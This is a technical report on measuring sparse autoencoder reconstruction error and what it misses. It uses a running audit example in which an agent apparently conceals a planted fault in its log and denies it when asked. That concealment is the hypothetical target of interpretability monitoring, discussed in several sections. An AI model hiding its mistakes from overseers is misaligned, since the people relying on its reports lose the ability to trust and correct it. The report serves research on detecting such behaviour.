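An ordinary SAE fits this scheme. Let each question be "what is the activation at this token?", with the token chosen at random, and let $D$ be the squared distance. The risk is then the mean squared reconstruction error, and the FVU is a rescaled version of it. So the FVU evaluates an SAE on only this kind of question. A safety team is more likely to ask what the agent would answer if a direction were removed, and the dictionary that does best on the first kind of question need not do best on the second.

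Because the risk is an average, a poor choice of $\mu$ can let a useless explanation score well. If the agent conceals something in one transcript out of 1,000, the explanation "this model never conceals anything" is correct for 99.9% of randomly chosen transcripts. A team looking for concealment has to give the rare cases more weight or report the explanation's errors on them separately.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

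*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that people tend to lump together as fragility.

Estimation error comes from limited data and from arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Suppose the audit team had found its latent by testing all 16,000 latents of an SAE for a correlation with concealment, at the usual 5% threshold. About 800 would pass by chance even if none were related to concealment. The dead salmon fMRI study demonstrated the same problem, and standard corrections for multiple tests deal with it.

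Misspecification means that even the best explanation a method allows fits badly. If a typical activation combined 100 features and the SAE could use only 50 latents at a time, even the best possible dictionary would generally leave something out, no matter how much text it was trained on.

Several incompatible explanations of a network can fit equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of two features that always occur together, which no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate. Training for sparsity as well can make this worse. If the two features always appear in the same proportion, a single merged latent reconstructs them as accurately as two latents would, and it needs fewer active latents. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a fundamental premise of SAEs is that training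 for reconstruction and sparsity together yields the network's own features, but that premise fails in this case.

The audit has the same weakness. An agent that overlooked the fault in its log would also answer "No", so a latent for overlooking faults could produce the same counts as in the table. Joshi and colleagues give the example of honesty and formality, which one can't tell apart using only examples where they occur together. They conclude that a latent's label holds relative to the examples used to test it. The audit team could add transcripts in which the agent mentions the fault in its working notes and then denies it.

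A measurement and a claim are mismatched when the number, even if accurate, measures something other than what is claimed. This would happen if the team cited the 40 detections out of 50 as proof that the network uses concealment to choose its answer. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights exposes some of these mismatches.

More data of the same kind helps only with estimation error. Non-identifiability is the hardest of the four to detect, because every competing explanation scores well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured it in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In it they found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 535.8 valid ways to interpret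 each sub-network as a set of logic gates. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Nobody can do such a count for a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown, but size alone is no reason to expect it to disappear.

A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how several explanations can fit the same behaviour and how interventions can separate them. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. "The behaviour runs through A", "it runs through B" and "it runs through both" all predict the ordinary output. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both" but doesn't decide between A and B. Switching off A doesn't change the output, so "it runs through A" is wrong. Switching off B rules out "it runs through B" in the same way, which leaves "both".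 If the agent had two latents that could each produce a denial, ablating either one alone would change nothing, and a careless team would conclude that the network used neither. The right experiments are obvious in this toy network, but in a language model, backup pathways may come into play only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

The paper's reporting workflow follows from these failures. Researchers state the behaviour, the inputs and the three choices, and report how much risk remains for the best explanation they found. They check whether other explanations fit equally well and, if so, report the whole set instead of picking one. They give the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and methods of analysis, and compare the finding with what the same method returns on systems that lack the mechanism. Finally, they say whether the claim is descriptive,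 predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. Much of this takes little compute, because researchers can resample stored activations without retraining anything.

A team following this workflow can still choose questions that favour its preferred explanation, but readers can at least see which questions it chose. Asking fewer questions doesn't help with identifiability, because when some explanation answers every question exactly, removing questions can never rule out any of its rivals. I expect teams to struggle with listing the rivals, because for a real network the list can include only explanations somebody has thought of.

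### Different aims need different error measurements

How precisely a finding must be stated depends on what its users want from it. Realists think that a network runs a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, but that the best explanation depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for aiming at full understanding because he thinks it is more likely to carry over to future systems. He wants researchers to replace a model's activations with ones simulated from the written explanations and check that the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he knows of. A commenter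 replied that full understanding is probably out of reach, because being certain of even one answer requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network.

Realists need nearly all the measurements in this report. They need a very small reconstruction error, because whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct could be part of the algorithm, and they need independently trained SAEs to agree. They also have to test the network itself to show that the parts they found are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

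Pragmatists judge an explanation by what it lets them do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. The team had reduced its SAEs' approximation error but couldn't tell how much a lower, still non-zero error mattered. It learned more from concrete tasks, such as testing its prediction that classifiers built on SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar inputs, which proved mostly false. A pragmatist can largely ignore the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), but needs to know the error rate on the task, for inputs like those in deployment, and how it compares with the error rate of simpler methods.

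Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is weak evidence unless it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail at the real goal. I think this objection is decisive for the audit, because a detector that picks up only oversights would pass the team's test but miss an agent that had noticed the fault and was lying about it.

Peng and colleagues take a third position, which is that SAEs should be used mainly to find unknown concepts. They base this on a split in the published results. In the studies where SAEs did badly, the researchers had chosen the concept beforehand. In one study of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. In another, prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model more effectively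 than an SAE did. This is not very surprising, since a reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the activation it came from.

The result of each successful study was a concept. Researchers studying how a model writes a rhyming couplet found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ends in that word. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions on the model confirmed it. Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in such work, because once people know the concept, they can label it in the data themselves. But if a latent suggests that a model is concealing something, the text may show no trace of it, so confirming it takes experiments on the network.

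For discovery, the main number to report is the share of leads that hold up in fresh data. The share of real concepts that the search missed matters only for a claim that nothing else is there. Exploratory work can meet a lower standard because each lead still has to be checked in fresh data, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its framework entirely. The exemption ends when a team reports a lead as a finding, and the team can't test that lead on the same transcripts that suggested it.

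### Rewriting the audit's sentence

The audit team's data support three claims, each narrower than the draft sentence.

1. In 500 transcripts ending with a question about faults, the latent was active on 40 of the 50 in which the agent denied a planted fault, and on 20 of the 450 others.
2. In the spliced model, ablating the latent on the 60 transcripts where it was active lowered the log-odds of "No" against "Yes" by 0.9 on average.
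3. Among the 440 transcripts where the latent was inactive, the agent denied a planted fault in 10.

Giving the detection counts is more exact than saying "the model has a concealment feature", because the counts don't show whether the latent responds to concealment, to oversight or to something else that distinguishes those transcripts.

The ablation result replaces the phrase "makes it hide its mistakes", but so far it applies only to the spliced model. The revised claim should specify how the team built that model, including the rule for choosing active latents. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, for example, apply a TopK rule in their evaluations without assuming that every SAE was trained with one. To make the claim about the original network, the team would have to remove the latent's contribution from the original activation and measure the answer again. The team should also report results for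 the 40 denials and the 20 other transcripts separately. If the effect is as large on the other 20, the latent may push the agent towards "No" regardless of the truth.

The last count contradicts the claim that "in 88% of our tests it was hiding nothing", because by the team's own definition the agent was concealing a fault in 10 of those 440 transcripts. The other 430 contain no denial of a planted fault, but the team did not ask about anything else the agent might have been hiding.

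## Measuring reconstruction error

The audit team got all its results from latents, so it needs to know how much of the activation those latents fail to reconstruct. Researchers usually measure this with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), or with "variance explained", which is 1 minus the FVU. Two teams can get very different values for the same SAE, and an SAE with a very low FVU can still lack a direction that the network depends on.

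### Computing the FVU

The team runs the network on text outside the SAE's training data, records the activations at the chosen layer, and passes each one through the SAE. It then sums the squared lengths of the error vectors and divides the result by the sum of the activations' squared distances from their mean.

Subtracting the mean is called centring. Activations often cluster far from zero, and the decoder's bias can reproduce the middle of the cluster without using any latents. Without centring, this improves the SAE's score. Researchers differ over which mean to subtract. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* uses the mean of the data being scored, while Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use the mean of the training activations. The choice hardly matters when the scored text resembles the training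 text. On unusual text, using the training mean makes the denominator larger, which improves the SAE's score.

Teams also differ in how they average over tokens. *PSA*, an online note on the definition, distinguishes the ratio of the two sums, as above, from the average of a separate ratio for each token. It attributes the second version to SAELens, a software library for SAEs, and SAEBench, a set of benchmarks. A reader who sees only "FVU" can't tell which version was used. Suppose 99 tokens each have a squared distance of 10 from the mean and a squared error of 3, and one more token has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 1. The ratio of sums is 298/10,990, or about 0.027, while the average of ratios is about 0.297.

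Tokens like the hundredth are common, and the first token of a text is usually one of them. Delisle and Tan scored one published SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model, on text cut into chunks of different lengths. The SAE's FVU rose about fivefold, from 0.024 with chunks of 128 tokens to 0.063 with 512 and 0.119 with 2,049, because first tokens make up a smaller share of the text when chunks are longer. Leaving out the first token of each 128-token chunk raised the FVU to 0.040. Teams should therefore report the chunk length and which tokens they left out.

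The error on a particular token can also differ greatly from the average. If every token contributes equally to the total variance, an FVU of 0.10 could come from 0.10 on every token, or from 0.05 on 90% of tokens and 0.55 on the other 10%. The median and 95th percentile of the per-token ratios would distinguish the two cases. Intervals for any of these figures should be based on resampling whole documents instead of single tokens, since tokens from the same document tend to resemble each other.

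For the audit, the FVU matters most at the token just before the agent's answer. Centring also makes the biggest difference there, because 500 transcripts that end in the same question probably have similar activations at that token. If these activations lie at an average squared distance of 80 from the mean for general text but only 20 from their own mean, and the average squared error is 8, the FVU is 0.10 with the general mean and 0.40 with their own. The first FVU measures how well the SAE captures what sets these transcripts apart from ordinary text. The second measures how well it captures the differences among the transcripts, which is what the team needs to tell denials from honest answers.

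### Text unlike the training text

Most published scores come from the kind of text the SAE was trained on. For He and colleagues, that was educational web pages, even though they were studying models tuned to follow instructions.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the type of text can affect reconstruction error. They trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on general web text and used a published SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. The table converts their figures for variance explained to FVU.

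| Text | SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B | SAE for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.281 | 0.328 |
| United Nations debates | 0.307 | 0.332 |
| Chemistry | 0.429 | 0.449 |
| Russian | 0.545 | 0.343 |

Russian text nearly doubled the error of one SAE and barely affected the other, so guessing which texts will be unfamiliar to an SAE is not enough. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) scored SAEs on five datasets each and found that those trained on web text varied more across datasets than those trained on text the language model had generated itself. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the published Gemma Scope SAEs explained roughly 71% to 77% of the variance on Wikipedia and Wikidata, compared with 93% to 95% for SAEs of a similar design trained for the paper. Some of that gap may come from differences in size and sparsity.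 The figures also varied a lot by layer. For one Gemma Scope SAE size on Wikipedia, the average over six layers was 75.5%, with a 95% interval of ±13 points.

This kind of failure can affect exactly the concept a safety team cares about. Other researchers had found a single direction in chat models that controls whether the models refuse a request. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* applied SAEs trained on web text to a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. These SAEs couldn't reconstruct the refusal direction from a few interpretable latents, and steering the model with their most refusal-related latent worked less well than steering with the direction itself. The paper proposes training a new SAE on chat data to fix this.

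Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation. Most of the squared length of activations lies along a limited number of dominant directions, and an SAE's dictionary comes to favour those that dominate in its training text. The dominant directions are different in other text. In the simplest case, if the dictionary covers one direction and the new activations lie along another 30 degrees away, projecting them onto the dictionary's direction loses sin² 30°, or a quarter, of their squared length.

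For the general case, take the $r$ leading directions of the dictionary and the $r$ leading directions of the new activations. Let $\Delta$ measure the distance between the two subspaces, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average squared length that falls outside a subspace. Lim and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{dictionary}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

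Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the average squared lengths of the new activations along their strongest and weakest directions, and $\gamma$ is the drop in this value from the $r$-th strongest direction to the next. If $\gamma$ is above zero, any misalignment adds reconstruction error, which grows roughly with the square of the distance. In a small artificial network, both the distance and the reconstruction error rose as the researchers made the inputs less like the training data.

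The theorem covers only part of an SAE's error, leaving out error from the encoder and from the limit on active latents. Lim and colleagues' experiment shows that these matter. They rotated a dictionary for GPT-2 until its leading directions matched those of prompts designed to provoke hallucinations, which brought $\Delta$ to zero. But one of their scores, which measures how far the model's preferred answer weakens when they remove the most important latents, worsened from 0.74 to 0.44. It rose to 0.96 only when they also refitted the decoder to the new activations. The full adjustment used about 2,000 activations and took half a second, but it improved the scores only slightly on the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

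Koriagin and colleagues instead trained a second SAE, with 1,024 latents, to predict what the first one failed to reconstruct. This cut the Qwen model's FVU on Russian from 0.545 to 0.275 and left the FVU on general text almost unchanged. Retraining the whole SAE on the United Nations debates halved the error on those debates but raised the FVU on general text from 0.281 to 0.485.

Adding a second SAE leaves the original latents and their decoder directions unchanged, so it doesn't affect their labels, though the new latents need labels of their own. Adjusting the decoder is riskier because, as Lim and colleagues point out, a latent's meaning can change when its decoder direction moves, even if its activation strengths stay the same. Both methods need examples of the new text, which a safety team may not have before deployment.

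Computing the FVU takes no labelled examples, so a team can keep doing it after deployment. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does something like this with SAEs that steer CLIP, a model that classifies images. When the FVU on the incoming images is too high, the system leaves CLIP unsteered. This removed most of the harm from steering on unfamiliar images and kept most of the gains where reconstruction was good. A monitor for concealment could similarly flag poorly reconstructed transcripts for human review, but a low FVU wouldn't show that the monitor was working.

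### How much a small FVU can leave out

The reason is that the FVU is a weighted average. Pick any set of perpendicular directions that together span the activation space. Let $s_i$ be the share of the total variance along direction $i$, and let $F_i$ be the fraction of that share which the SAE leaves unexplained. Squared lengths add across perpendicular directions, so

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i s_i F_i \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad F_i \le \frac{\text{FVU}}{s_i}$$

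At an FVU of 0.10, the SAE must capture at least half the variance along any direction that holds 20% of the total, but it may completely miss a direction that holds 10% or less. In general, the FVU gives no guarantee about a direction whose share of the variance is no larger than the FVU itself.

An SAE can miss many directions and still have a low reconstruction error. If an activation has 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, an SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained could miss about 410 whole directions, and with superposition, that space could hold far more than 410 features. The SAE could miss even more if the variance is unequal. If 100 directions held 90% of the variance, it could miss the other 3,996 entirely and still leave only 10% of the variance unexplained. Real SAEs probably spread their error more evenly than this, but confirming it requires examining the error vectors,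 because the unexplained fraction is the same either way.

Rare features are especially easy to lose because they contribute so little to the total variance. Suppose a feature is present on one token in 1,000 and, when present, adds a squared length equal to 5% of the average variance per token. It then accounts for about 0.005% of the total variance. Missing it would raise an FVU of 0.10000 to only about 0.10005, even though the error would be substantial on the tokens where the feature is present. Scoring those tokens separately would partly solve the problem, but only if researchers can identify them.

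This matters because the network uses directions with little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that had to report two unrelated properties of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network reported both without error on new data. In the layer just before the output, the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for about 5%. An SAE on that layer could therefore have an FVU of 0.05 and still lose everything about the nonlinear property.

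The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024), defines these shares by how well a linear regression predicts the activations from the property alone. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so learning order explains only part of the imbalance. The study also reports similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If concealment is a hard property that a language model learns late, it may well have a small share of the variance, though nobody has measured this.

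### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Conversely, language models have a direction with enormous variance that carries little information about the text. It comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Later layers direct attention to these tokens, and the values are often nearly the same whatever the text. These values can account for most of the variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most.

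Delisle and Tan studied ten language models and found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. In GPT-2, where it accounted for about 97%, they replaced each activation's PC1 value with the average for that token position. The model's prediction loss rose only from 3.929 to 3.933. Using a single average for all positions instead raised the loss to 4.728. GPT-2's predictions evidently depend on PC1 being large at the right position, but on almost nothing else about it. Replacing PC1 by position increased the loss much more in Qwen-2.5-7B, so PC1 carries other useful information in at least some models.

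To see what this does to the FVU, put PC1 in one group and all other directions, which Delisle and Tan call content, in another. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the weighted average has two terms:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In these experiments, it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives a correction factor:

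$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

The formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% on all nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it. The table shows six of them. The SAEs use a TopK rule with 64 active latents, and the scores come from 200,000 held-out tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
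|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but only 67.0% of the content. They have the best total FVU of the nine models and the worst content FVU. Koriagin and colleagues reported 71.9% for their SAE on the same model, which is far below 99.96% but slightly above 67.0%. The two SAEs are at different layers, so these figures don't rank them, but they show that the headline percentages are hardly comparable.

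An SAE can be better despite a higher total error. Delisle and Tan also rescaled Qwen's activations before training to even out their variance across directions. The total error rose 2.4-fold, but the content error fell by 39%, and the model predicted text better with this SAE spliced in than with the standard one.

### Why the most important latents failed to recur

The same direction also distorts rankings of latents by importance, which are common. Delisle and Tan set each latent to zero in the spliced model and took the rise in prediction loss as its importance. They then retrained the SAE from a different random start and counted a latent as matched if the new dictionary contained a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, the most important latents were harder to find again than randomly chosen ones, contrary to what one would expect. On average, 47 of the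 top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Across the five worst-affected models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match.

This happens because latents can rebuild a single direction in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and an activation is (100, 0). One latent pointing along (1, 0) with a strength of 100 reproduces it exactly. Two latents pointing along (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), each with a strength of 100, also reproduce it exactly, because their sideways parts cancel. A TopK rule limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so it doesn't favor the single latent as long as the limit allows both latents in the pair. With more dimensions, the pair can tilt in any sideways direction, and each training run produces a different arrangement.

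The example also shows why such latents look important. Setting one of the pair to zero leaves (50, −86.6), which has half the intended signal and a large sideways component that was never in the activation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent, leaving PC1 intact. This still caused 88% to 100% of the damage, so the apparent importance came mostly from breaking the cancellation. Only about 1% of active latents behave this way, but they fill the top of the ranking in the worst-affected models.

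If this account is right, penalising strength should help, because the tilted pair needs a total strength of 200 where the single latent needs 100. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. SAEs of the older design, which penalises strength from the start, had at least 95% of their top latents matched in every model tested.

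Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back before the activation returns to the network. In the models where important latents had recurred less often than others, the share of the top 50 latents that were matched rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error fell by 0.8–4.9% in most models and by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. On tokens with massive activations, the standard Qwen SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1.

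For an existing SAE, excluding latents partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking gave matched shares of 77.5% to 96% without retraining. Neither remedy makes the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. Roughly half of all latents still had no match, a problem other studies of random seeds have also found.

The effect is weak in some models. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents already had matches before any correction. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component (PC1) holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents had matches. Excluding the first token cuts PC1's share from about 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

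Many published SAEs need little correction because their developers excluded special tokens or rescaled the activations. The content FVU is typically 2% to 5% higher than the total for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total. Qwen Scope's developers dropped extreme activations from the training data for their collection of SAEs. One of these SAEs has an FVU of 0.24 on ordinary tokens. When Delisle and Tan included the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, the FVU rose to 1.02, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Dropping those tokens is a reasonable choice, but the resulting score doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructs them.

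### The figures to publish

A report should give a few figures for reconstruction error instead of a single percentage, and state which inputs each was measured on and how the activations were centred. The audit team's report might look like the following example, which uses invented values.

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Total FVU on held-out web text, ratio of sums, all tokens, chunks of 1,024 | 0.01 |
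| Share of variance along PC1 | 95% |
| Content FVU on the same text | 0.20 |
| Median and 95th percentile of content FVU per token | 0.18 and 0.45 |
| Average number of active latents | 64 |
| Content FVU on recent transcripts from deployment | 0.30 |
| Content FVU at the token before the answer, 500 audit transcripts, centred on their own mean | 0.35 |
| The same for the 50 denials | 0.40 |

Someone who reported only the first row would have written that "the SAE explains 99% of the variance". The seventh row matters more for the concealment claim, because any direction that accounts for less than 35% of the content variance among the audit transcripts could be missing from the reconstruction. The direction that separates a lie from an honest answer could easily be one of these.

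## Finding out what the reconstruction leaves out

The team can examine the error vectors to check whether that direction is missing. Experiments since 2024 have found a good deal of structure in the errors of current SAEs, but it is still unclear how much of it consists of features.

### How predictable the error is

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" for the part of activations that SAEs leave unexplained. Gao and colleagues had found that reconstruction error seems to approach a floor above zero as SAEs grow, and Engels and colleagues wanted to know what the remaining error consists of.

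They ran three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and passed the activations through published SAEs. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. They then fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 activations and scored them on another 97,000. One predicts the squared length of the error from the activation, and the other predicts the whole error vector:

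$$\|e(x)\|_2^2 \approx a^\top x \qquad\qquad e(x) \approx Bx$$

Here $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$, $a$ is a vector and $B$ is a square matrix. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variance that the regression predicts.

The abstract gives over 90% for the length and about half for the vector. The full results range from 70% to 95% for the length and from 15% to 72% for the vector, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE. The vector was harder to predict for SAEs with more latents or more active latents.

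Engels and colleagues checked some trivial explanations. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so the regression might only have been predicting this shrinkage. If so, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5. Simple facts such as the token's identity or the activation's length predicted the size of the error much worse than the full activation did, except in the first few layers.

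The earlier three-dimensional example shows why a missing feature would make the error predictable. If the dictionary had no latent 3, then whenever latents 1 and 2 were both active, the error would be the activation's component along (0.8, −0.6, 0), and a fixed matrix that projects onto this direction would predict it perfectly. If the dictionary includes latent 3 but only two latents can be active, the TopK rule still drops latent 3 for the activation (3, 2, 2). For (3, 2, 1), latent 2 has the lower score, so the rule drops latent 2 instead and the error is (0, 0, 1). No fixed matrix can predict the error for all activations when the dropped latent changes in this way.

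Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into linear error, $Bx$, which the regression predicts, and nonlinear error, the remainder $e(x) - Bx$. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed about the same when the number of latents increased and the number of active latents was fixed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger dictionary came from reducing the linear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also shrank a little.

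Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though less well as the size difference grew. For the audit, switching to a larger SAE may therefore help least on the transcripts where the current one does worst.

### What the two parts may contain

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which could be noise or anything else that a few directions can't capture. If the SAE has learned only the $m$ most common features, and those imperfectly, its error has three sources:

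$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\text{Introduced}(x)}_{\text{the SAE's own distortion}}$$

Here $y_i$ is a feature's direction and $w_i$ its strength. They suggest that the linear part is mostly absent features and the dense component, while the nonlinear part is mostly distortion.

They tested this on artificial activations whose makeup they knew. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, hid some latents, and added noise either to these activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the distortion had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the SAE's output. The method failed when they built the activations from random vectors instead, so it depends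 on real features being arranged much like SAE latents.

The two parts differed less clearly on real errors. A new SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These gaps favour the hypothesis, but an SAE that leaves 54% unexplained has not broken the linear part down cleanly into missing features. Both parts matter to the network, since adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

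Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and searched for better activation strengths on each token than the encoder's. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left its nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Two studies give more direct evidence that some of the error is learnable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the split with SAEs trained on clinical text. Their errors were smaller than Gemma Scope's, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable, which suggests that Gemma Scope had missed linear structure that an SAE could represent. Koriagin and colleagues trained a second SAE on the errors of a first one and halved the error on Russian text, which would have been impossible if that error had been noise.

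The dense component may also be more than noise. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were training artefacts. They removed these latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, and it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse latents didn't have this effect. Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and one pair helps control how uncertain the model's predictions are. Because SAEs assume sparsity, they may well leave other dense signals in the error.

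Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out which features the best possible dictionary can leave out under the standard loss. The dictionary can leave out a feature that varies widely while each latent is inactive. But if "labrador" occurs only when a "dog" latent is active, the best dictionary has to absorb some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Similarly, if the agent lies only when a latent for denials is active, that latent could absorb the direction for lying. The team would then find little trace of lying in the reconstruction error and would also have no latent for it.

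Dorrell also shows that adding latents no longer reduces this loss once every activation's reconstruction error has a norm of at most $\lambda$, the weight on the sparsity penalty. So even a dictionary of unlimited size can leave part of every activation unreconstructed. These results describe a perfectly optimised dictionary on its training data, which real SAEs only approximate.

### Whether the error does more damage than noise

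An earlier result had made SAE errors look more damaging than random errors of the same size. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the true activations. He measured how much each replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. In the residual stream, the reconstructions raised KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. He called the errors pathological and concluded that they were systematic.

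This result is open to doubt because of the random points used for comparison. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a network may barely respond to changes along directions in which they vary little. A step in a completely random direction lies mostly along those directions, so almost any real error looks bad by comparison.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap and then tried two fairer comparisons. One used the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, and the other used the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Steps of the same length in these directions generally produced a KL divergence close to that of the SAE reconstructions. In layer 6 it was nearly the same, but other layers still showed differences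 that they couldn't explain. Engels and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they cite it as showing that the effect disappears.

Matching the covariance doesn't reproduce everything about real activations, either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations built from SAE latents to match some statistical and geometric properties of real ones. Small changes to a real activation hardly affect GPT-2's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stability.

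Gurnee's ratio is therefore no longer good evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful. In the fairer comparison, the SAE error still did about as much damage as the difference between two real activations, which is a sum of features if features are directions that add up. The artificial differences did nearly as much damage, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the error contains missing features or noise that lies in the same directions.

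### Testing for one named concept

A safety team usually cares about one concept, and it can test for it directly if it has labelled examples. The team trains the same simple classifier separately on four inputs: the raw activations, the reconstructions, the latents and the error vectors. The classifier is usually logistic regression, because it only has to find one direction that separates the two classes.

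The gap between the raw activation and the reconstruction shows how much easily readable information about the concept the SAE lost. The latents need more care, because a linear classifier on the reconstruction is also a linear classifier on the latents:

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = (W_{\text{dec}}^\top w)\cdot f(x) + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

With enough examples, a classifier that uses all the latents should do at least as well as one that uses the reconstruction. A more informative test is to limit the classifier to one latent or a few. If it then does much worse than the classifier that uses the reconstruction, the reconstruction contains the concept, but the concept is spread over many latents.

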